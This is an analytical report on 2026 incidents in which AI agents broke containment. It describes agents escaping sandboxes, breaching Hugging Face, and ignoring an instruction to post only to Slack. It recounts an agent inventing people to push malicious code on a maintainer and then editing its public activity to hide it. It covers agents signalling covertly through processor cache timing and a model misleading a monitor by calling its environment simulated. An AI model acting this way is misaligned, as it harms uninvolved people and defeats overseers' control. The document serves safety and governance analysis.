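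In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. This happened in nine of the 43 runs of Mythos 5, one of the 35 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 runs of five other models. The choice of model therefore seems to matter as well as the set-up. But the runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

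In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI had seen no clearer example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

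A model that hides something from a stranger to finish a task shows that it will conceal its actions when that helps, even if nobody has trained it to have a secret plan, though this concealment is not scheming.

It is less clear what the agents knew. AISI had not told them not to deceive outsiders, because it had not thought models with alignment training needed that instruction. It cannot yet say how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario. In some runs an error in the instructions led them to think no permitted solution existed, but agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly. AISI says that in several cases the attempts failed only because people were vigilant, not because of any technical barrier.

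### Other cases

Meta and Google also had incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* mentions one at Meta. It treats the series of incidents as a supply-chain problem, since three laboratories had used the same outside vendor, and one vendor's mistake can expose several developers at once.

In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green writes that Google "coaxed" its Gemini model into "gently savaging some websites". If Google's staff did steer the model towards the websites, the case is weaker evidence about what Gemini would do unprompted. Green also describes a late-September incident in which an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot, after which the company paused some training. OpenAI's improvements after July had evidently not closed every route.

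| Case | Was a working barrier in place? | Did the system have reason to know? | What was it pursuing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Yes, with one permitted service | Yes, and some agents wrote that they lacked permission | A better grade, and sometimes resources for the group |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | It knew the company was real but assumed it was a permitted target | The flag |
| Claude Mythos 5 at Anthropic | No | Yes, but it explained the evidence away | The flag |
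| Anthropic's internal model | No | Yes, but it misread the evidence until late in the run | The flag |
| AISI's agents, mostly Mythos 5 | Only around AISI's own systems | Unclear, and nobody had stated a limit | A solution to the exercise |

Only the OpenAI agents broke through a barrier. An agent doesn't need a barrier, however, to have reason to leave a stranger's computer alone.

### The case that the models are at fault

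In July the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* that OpenAI was treating a training problem as an infrastructure problem. He reasoned that if models keep trying to get out, better sandboxes only lower their success rate until more capable models arrive. "A stronger box is not the answer," he wrote. He thought developers needed to fix the training and that nobody knew how. He did not claim that isolation was impossible, and he thought it reasonable to ask why OpenAI had not used a full air gap. His answer was that it would have been annoying and expensive.

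A common reply is that the agents were only doing as they were told, since OpenAI had asked them to hack. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that the test was about hacking, that OpenAI had turned off some of the usual guardrails, and that it may have set up the environment badly. But he argues that misalignment was always going to look like this. In the best-known thought experiment on the subject, an AI follows an instruction to make as many paperclips as possible by converting the whole world into paperclips, which nobody wanted.

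Researchers at Redwood Research classified the misalignment as score-seeking. The agents seemed to care about their grade on the current task and made little effort to avoid being found out afterwards, whereas a schemer would have tried to keep its developers' trust. The researchers consider score-seeking less dangerous than scheming but still serious. A score-seeking AI that helps with safety research might produce convincing work that solves nothing. If it became capable enough, its surest way to get a high score might be to take control from the people who set the scores. Penalising the cheats that developers catch could also leave only those they can't catch, as in Hobbhahn's example of the stock trader.

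Redwood's researchers also saw the attack as evidence that models can go well beyond what their training rewarded, since OpenAI had presumably never rewarded a model for breaking into another company. That argument looks a little weaker after OpenAI's August report, which showed that training had reinforced smaller versions of the same behaviour. The agents still made a large jump from probing their tools to attacking a company.

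Later evidence also counts against the claim that nobody knows how to improve the training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which practised on early versions of exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Staff found the other version, which had learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions, much more usable, and it did only slightly worse on alignment tests. Anthropic chose that version and now calls the choice a mistake. In a later experiment, it gave a partly trained copy of the model more of these exercises. The copy's average score for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the version Anthropic had chosen.

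So developers have a method that helps, but competition for users gives them a reason to use too little of it. The figures come from simulated scenarios that Anthropic designed and another model graded. They show a reduction in biased reasoning but don't show that any model is free of it.

### The case that security was at fault

Many security practitioners saw nothing so new. Ross McKerchar, of the security company Sophos, said the Hugging Face breach was more about containment than about the attacker, and argued that the fundamentals of the past three decades still decide the outcome. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.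 Green adds that when OpenAI's staff rebuilt the crashed service, they left unpatched a flaw that had been public for weeks.

OpenAI's own figures support this reading. It ran the July tests without the protections that its customers' models have. When it measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, adding the instructions and surrounding software used in ChatGPT could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also did not run its monitors of the models' written reasoning on the July tests. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

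This last claim benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved the monitor after the incident using what it had learned about this behaviour. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the attack. The model's reasoning contained repeated claims that the environment was simulated, which the monitor treated as true. When researchers gave the monitor only the actions and their results, it flagged about half. A fault in the model had therefore weakened a safeguard that was supposed to be independent of it. But Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in all the incidents they were tested on.

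In *What if We’re Already “Solving” Alignment?*, the writer Richard Hanania (2026) gives a more hopeful version of the security reading. He imagines engineers who remove the seatbelts, airbags and automatic brakes from cars, crash them, and conclude from the damage to the dummies that cars are inherently unsafe. He thinks most of the alarming AI incidents resemble these crash tests, because developers had switched off the safeguards to test the models. He calls alignment a process, not an endpoint.

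The crash-test comparison is a good reason not to treat the incidents as forecasts of ordinary use. But crash tests take place on a closed track, where only dummies get hurt. Hugging Face, the owners of the 15 systems that installed Mythos 5's software, and the maintainer the agent tried to deceive had not agreed to be part of a test. Testing a car without its brakes is reasonable if the track has a strong fence, so the comparison strengthens the case for containment.

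Building that fence is also harder than talk of "the basics" suggests. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, a short post on his security blog, Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes a tester who concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine is not enough to hold a modern agent with hacking skills, because it exposes too much to attack. OpenAI's agents got through by exploiting flaws that its staff could not have patched, because nobody knew about them.

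Agents in separate sandboxes also affected one another. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), Green points out that they left instructions in a shared service and that these changed what other agents did. He compares this to a computer worm, which takes over one machine and uses it to reach the next, and warns that email or shared documents could carry the instructions between the personal agents that people use every day. In 2016, Babcock and colleagues had asked for containers that could run several tests at once without any exchange of information between them. OpenAI's containers did not meet that requirement, and each agent could draw on the discoveries of hundreds of others.

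### Known methods and where to spend the next dollar

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, the computer scientists behind the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, take a position between these two. They agree with the security practitioners that known methods of controlling agents would have prevented the Hugging Face incident and that OpenAI did not use them. But they don't think the problem is solved, because the methods will keep up with more capable agents only if developers invest in them, turn research into usable tools, and organise themselves so that staff use those tools. They want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and see standards for how companies are run as one of the best ways to slow careless development.

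They also argue that extra money would do more good if developers spent it on control, meaning safeguards outside the model, than on alignment, because companies have neglected control even though effective techniques exist. The 2026 cases partly support this. Anthropic says isolation would have prevented all of its incidents, and isolation would have been far cheaper than finding out why Mythos 5 reasons as it does.

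But control did not always work independently of alignment. The monitor accepted Mythos 5's excuses, and OpenAI's security staff would have had much less to do with a well-behaved agent, which would not have kept looking for a new route each time OpenAI closed one. Spending on control first makes sense while a missing barrier is the main problem. Once the barriers are good, the remaining risk will come mostly from how hard the model tries to get past them.

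Kapoor and Narayanan think recent events support their view that dangers will appear gradually. The agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from doing serious harm. They also admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. Their optimism depends on people also noticing a more capable agent's behaviour in time. Mythos 5's attempt to tidy up its public messages is an early sign that people may not.

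### Whether development had failed

The security reading, which blames the harm on a missing or unmonitored barrier, gives the least support to the claim that development has failed. But its defenders concede more than they usually notice, because a missing barrier would have done no harm if the models had been trustworthy. The 44 AISI runs that used other models had the same open internet and disabled filters, and no agent in them attacked anybody. Some of those models may only have lacked the ability to attack, but an open connection was clearly not enough to cause an attack.

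Those who read the failures as alignment problems also have to concede that most of the 2026 cases are poor evidence against containment, because most of the agents were not contained. Anthropic's exercises had no working barrier to the internet, and AISI had deliberately left internet access open. Of the three, only OpenAI's case tested a container against capable agents. The container failed, though OpenAI had left its best monitors off and let all the agents share one service. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

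If "failed" means that the design is wrong, the cases support the claim that development failed with OpenAI's internal model and Mythos 5. As the earlier calculation showed, an attempt to get around a barrier can be weak evidence when harmless agents often try it too. But these agents went much further and entered the systems of people with no connection to their task, and the reruns of Mythos 5 make an innocent misunderstanding unlikely. Yudkowsky's advice to look for the assumption that failed applies here, and both companies found part of the problem in their training.

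The cases are much weaker evidence that the projects are beyond rescue. Staff could still stop the agents, and Anthropic's newer models do better in simulations, although a 30% rate of severely harmful actions is far from safe.

Calling the systems "unfinished" is no longer a complete defence either, because Anthropic counts Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 among its production models. Anthropic says the filters it ships with its models would have blocked these attacks. Without those filters Mythos 5 attacked real systems, so by the definition used here it is not trustworthy. A company can still sell such a model and its customers can get useful work from it, which counts against the claim that containment has no value. But the company then needs the filters to keep working for as long as anyone uses the model, including people it does not know.

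## What developers do when a contained system proves untrustworthy

Anthropic kept Mythos 5 in production and relies on filters to restrain it. It could also have deleted the model, restored a copy from before the fault appeared, tried to train the fault out, or stopped the line of work that produced it. Whether development has "failed" depends partly on which of these a developer should choose, because each option implies a different meaning of "failed."

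### Five options

| Option | What it assumes | What it costs | What it concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the system and train another | The next system will differ in whatever caused the fault | A whole training run and the time it takes | The design is wrong |
| Return to an earlier version | The fault began after that version | The training done since | The later training was wrong, but the rest was sound |
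| Repair the system | Training removes the fault and doesn't just hide it | Little training, but a lot of testing | The work is unfinished |
| Keep using it under tighter limits | The barriers will hold against this system | Monitoring and lost usefulness, for as long as anyone uses it | Nothing, necessarily |
| Stop related work | The developer's other systems share the cause | Whatever those systems would have earned, and perhaps the company's lead | The project is beyond rescue, at least for now |

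A model's faults can persist after developers discard it, because developers use models to write training data for other models and to grade their answers. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers track every such use so they can undo the effects of a misaligned model, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*.

A divided company can easily agree to tighten the limits on a model, because doing so requires no judgment about the model itself. A manager who thinks the design is wrong and one who thinks the model merely needs more work can both vote for a better monitor. However, the tighter limits are a continuing expense.

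Developers who pause, rather than stop for good, expect to start again. They use the time to repair a model, replace it or build a better container, and they admit only that the work is unfinished.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic chose

In July 2026 OpenAI described a new model that could work towards an objective for a long time. Earlier models had stopped and reported back when a sandbox blocked them, but this one often looked for ways to act outside it. In one test, OpenAI told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The public benchmark's instructions were to submit results on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the model submitted them there instead.

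OpenAI restricted access to the model, then restored some of it with new safeguards. According to IT Brief UK, the monitor previously checked whether each action was allowed. It now follows the whole session and can pause the model if the model seems to be working around an instruction or boundary. OpenAI also treated the model as unfinished. It wrote new tests based on the incidents and changed the model's training because the model retained instructions less reliably in long sessions.

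The attack on Hugging Face led to a much larger interruption. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company first halted research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. Staff then reviewed each workload to decide which could safely resume. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. Its largest planned run was still on hold on 18 August, while smaller runs provided evidence about the models' behavior.

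OpenAI says all this brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitors permanently use roughly 20% as much computing power as the models they watch. If a monitor detects a likely breach of a critical boundary, it pages three teams, who must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

Commentators disagree about how much credit OpenAI deserves for the pause. Zvi Mowshowitz called it a substantial step, but noted that the company still planned to release its next model, Astra, as soon as possible. He also quotes Joshua Saxe, who thought the pause was plain self-interest, since no company wants to train models that break out of their containers and expose it to lawsuits. Mowshowitz agreed that self-interest played a large part, but argued that a company whose neglect has started to hurt its own business should not count as an example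 of the system working.

OpenAI paused again after 20 September, when a model in training got a message to an outside chatbot through the service that looks up network addresses. This pause, which has since ended, covered all training, testing and other use in which its most capable models could use tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, after staff had used teams of AI agents to attack the new barriers, fixed the weaknesses the agents found, and improved the monitoring and shutdown systems.

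The main condition is that OpenAI now trains frontier models without the live internet. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* describes the substitute as an "offline world" of stored web pages that agents can search. The restriction is to last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but OpenAI hasn't said what would justify it. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has also built a control that cuts off a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop order. In September, the run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert.

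OpenAI decided to discard the model that reached the chatbot and start a new training run. Zinner (2026) points out in *What Would It Take to Restart?* that the original training had already been penalising this behaviour. A single run shows little about how often this happens, and a model partway through training may still be unlearning bad habits. But in this case the developer itself didn't trust that training to fix the problem.

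Continuing the run might also have taught the model to fool the monitor. In August, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised this worry about OpenAI's plans in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. An OpenAI researcher replied that the company was trying to be careful and still had many details to work out.

GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October, is an intermediate case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists it among the models the company holds back when it needs more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI reportedly kept the base model for further training. A base model has been trained to predict text but not yet to act as an agent, so keeping it amounts to returning to an earlier version. OpenAI would be acknowledging a problem in the later training and assuming that the base model does not have it.

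Anthropic also used several of the options. It paused its higher-risk training environments for some weeks in the summer and then resumed most of them. Mowshowitz says Anthropic's risk report describes rewinding the training of Mythos after a bad alignment mistake. In November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and most expensive stage, by at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay was not a response to any incident.

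Smaller research runs continue during the pause, and Amodei says he will extend the delay if progress by January disappoints him, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from making models more capable to safety and security work, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

Neither company chose to stop for good. OpenAI says it will slow or stop work on systems it can't sufficiently safeguard, and cites the August pause as an example, but it also wrote in its newsletter, *Pacing our model development*, that "the point is not to stop progress".

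### Writing down why a run is safe

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally safety cases, before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as nuclear power have long used safety cases.

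*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that AI developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to release. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes OpenAI's guidelines on alignment training, containment and monitoring. Under the guidelines, developers should clean up training tasks that reward cheating, and block a training run if the model recognises tests more often than a set limit. The software that grades a model should not see the model's written reasoning, so that training doesn't teach the model to disguise it. Records of what agents did should go into storage that nobody can edit. The guidelines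 apply only to reinforcement learning, so a company could follow all of them and still need a separate argument for letting its own staff use the model.

OpenAI already had a safety case of some kind for the run that went wrong on 20 September. According to its incident report, which Zinner quotes, the case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt to do so.

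The assumption about the internet was false, and the one about monitoring was half true. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But when staff searched the logs, they found other requests that had reached the internet. Some had received a reply saying that the service had shut down. The monitor sometimes counted these as failed attempts because the model had learned nothing useful, although any reply meant that requests were getting through the barrier. A separate detector for this kind of traffic was running, but somebody had configured it to ignore the model's environment.

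In OpenAI's summary, neither assumption was about the model, so both would have read the same whether or not the model wanted to escape.

Writing the assumptions down was still useful. A developer who has committed to "the model cannot reach the internet" can't easily argue later that a little access was acceptable, and outsiders can check the statement against events. The published summary covered keeping the model contained and detecting an escape, but it did not cover what to do after one, and stopping the run took two and a half hours.

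### Whether a safety case may lean on the container

Yudkowsky objected to plans that work only if containment holds. OpenAI's training plan is openly one of these. *Managing frontier AI risk* says that because the company "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", it relies heavily on sandboxing during training. Alignment is supposed to matter more once staff and customers use the model.

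Suppose developers estimate in the safety case for one run that the model has a 20% chance of trying to escape and a 1% chance of succeeding if it tries. For another run, they estimate a 1% chance of trying and a 20% chance of succeeding. Both runs have an estimated 0.2% chance of escape. If the container turns out not to work at all, that chance rises to 20% for the first run, which relied on containment, but only to 1% for the second, which relied on alignment.

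The arithmetic is symmetrical, so it doesn't clearly favour Yudkowsky. If the estimate of the model's behaviour is instead the worthless one, and the model is certain to try to escape, the chance of an escape is 1% for the run with the strong container and 20% for the run with the supposedly well-behaved model. A safety case should therefore rely on whichever estimate is less likely to be badly wrong.

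For a model in the middle of training, the container may well be a more reliable safeguard than the model's own behaviour. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out that models in development may not have finished their alignment training, so there is little good behaviour to rely on yet. Engineers can attack a container thousands of times and count how many attacks succeed. They can test a model's behaviour just as often, but a model that recognises the tests may pass them all.

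The container's advantage shrinks as models improve, because the developer tests it by having existing models attack it, then uses it to hold the next model. OpenAI's results are already mixed. According to Engadget, OpenAI's agents escaped from the virtual machines meant to isolate them. They also found a way to signal to one another by changing the contents of a processor's cache, a small store of recently used data, and timing how long data took to load. This is almost exactly the kind of covert channel Lampson described in 1973.

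OpenAI says it fixed these flaws. The Tribune quotes its overall conclusion that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from the monitors. That is much weaker than saying that no route exists. To judge whether the container would hold a determined and more capable model, a reader would need to know how difficult any harder routes were to exploit and whether the monitors would have caught an agent using one.

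The defence of OpenAI's approach is that a training safety case only has to show that the run won't do serious harm while it lasts, and that developers can decide later whether to trust the finished model. Yudkowsky could accept that for a run whose developers would be astonished by an escape attempt. After July and September, OpenAI's staff could hardly be astonished by one. They built new barriers because they expect attempts, and by the definition of reliance used earlier in this report, the project goes ahead only because of the container.

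The objection therefore still applies to OpenAI's training runs, and answering it fully would mean not running them until alignment was further along. A less drastic, partial answer would be to require each safety case to state what would happen if the container failed. A run in which failure would lead to a brief and harmless connection to a chatbot is different from one in which the consequences are unknown.

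### Who decides

Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, a Safety Advisory Group assessed the safeguards and advised management, which made the final decision, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee such decisions, according to the company's November post. Under its September guidelines, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run. The company would also judge the performance of the managers responsible partly on how they handled safety.

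A veto is useful only if its holder can bear the consequences of using it. A research head who stops a run delays a product that colleagues have worked on for months, and most of them will think the decision was wrong if the run would have gone well. This is a reason to involve someone from outside the company in the decision.

The closest example so far is a pilot in which METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors, and a way for Codex agents to escape their restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions.

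OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could redact sensitive material. The evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redacted material, though they expect more openness next time. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked this when they published on 22 October. OpenAI had resumed training three weeks earlier, so the review came too late to help the public judge the restart.

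*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says that evaluators with employee-like access have begun work at Anthropic as well, and Amodei wants the law to require them. According to UA.News, he also wants a regulator that can block the release of a dangerous model. Zinner thinks the open question is whether outsiders will see the evidence before a company restarts, not just afterwards. Under the arrangements described so far, the company that lost control of a model also judges whether it has regained control.

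Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the same complaint about Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one, and Anthropic decides when its security is good enough. The post accepts that Anthropic did move something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement would be a legal risk. But the prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors.

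### The pledge Anthropic changed

A company can constrain itself by announcing in advance what would make it stop development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that early policies set conditions for halting development if a company's safeguards were insufficient. Anthropic pledged in its policy to pause in that situation. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

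Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic may often lack such a lead. OpenAI had made a milder allowance in 2025, reserving the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as overall risk did not rise.

Anthropic's change has some merit. If a careful company stops, careless ones that continue may end up with the most capable models, and a pledge that managers would break under pressure does little good. Anthropic also later delayed its next model without waiting for its rivals, though its new policy presumably did not require the delay.

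But a pledge settles the question before anyone has a model to lose. Once the pledge is gone, the decision falls to people who have just spent a great deal on a system that nearly works, when a competitor may be about to release a better one. They may still decide well, as Anthropic's staff perhaps did in November, but outsiders can't predict whether they will and can't point to a broken promise if they don't.

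### Why repair and tighter limits usually win

Suppose a developer has spent 100 units training a model that turns out to be untrustworthy. Repairing it would cost 5 more, and training a replacement would cost 60. The 100 units are gone either way, so they shouldn't affect the choice, but people find it hard to ignore them.

In the earlier comparison of repair with a fresh start, a repaired model that passes a strong test still has about a 4.1% chance of being untrustworthy. A replacement that passes the same test has about a 0.5% chance, if the first failure was bad luck. The replacement costs 55 units more and lowers the risk by about 3.6 percentage points, so it is worthwhile if an untrustworthy model would do more than about 1,500 units of harm.

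That calculation applies to a developer that bears all of the harm. In July, Hugging Face and its users bore part of it. A developer that expects to bear only a tenth of the harm would choose repair until the total harm reached about 15,000 units.

Competition also pushes developers toward repair. Suppose 40 of the replacement's 60 units represent customers who go to a rival during the delay. The developer does lose them, so counting them is not a fallacy, as counting the original 100 would be. But society loses less, because those customers still get a model. If the rival's model is about as good and as safe, the extra cost to society is 15 units, and a fresh start is worthwhile once the harm exceeds about 420. For any harm between 420 and 15,000 units, the developer will repair a model that everyone else would prefer it to replace. The gap narrows if the rival is careless, because the customers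 would then be moving to a more dangerous model.

Tighter limits are popular for the same reason. The developer keeps its customers and the model, and pays for the limits gradually through computing bills.

This account suggests changing developers' incentives, and the companies have begun to ask for something like that. In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, raised the idea of a voluntary pause that rival companies would take together, though Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, expected agreement to be difficult. On 30 November OpenAI said its own pause had hurt it competitively, and that it had accepted this without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. The Greek news site InfoCom reports that OpenAI now wants common standards, so that companies which take more precautions aren't at a disadvantage.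 These companies also benefit from rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow, but that doesn't make the argument for common standards wrong.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, Lifland (2026) thinks all of this is too little. He favours the fifth option: pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and the United States doesn't have a lead that long.

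Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not get there first, that the benefits are large, and that people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei barely argues for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, set a similar condition for stopping in an interview that Zinner describes. If there were no way to contain the laboratories' experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down", but he expects them to solve the problem as engineers solve others.

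Both conditions require someone to conclude that safe development is impossible, and separate accidents will rarely establish that, since each has its own cause and fix. Bowman's rule for Anthropic's bumpers, which is to change plans if attempts keep failing in the same way, is easier to apply. OpenAI's agents looked for a route onto the internet in July, and another of its models did so in September, after a great deal of work on the sandboxes and the training. The behaviour was much the same both times, although the hole in the barriers was different. Two failures are probably too few to show that the plan should change, and OpenAI has changed both its barriers and its training since. But a company that counts only the holes will always find that it has closed the latest one, so it should also count its models' attempts to get out.
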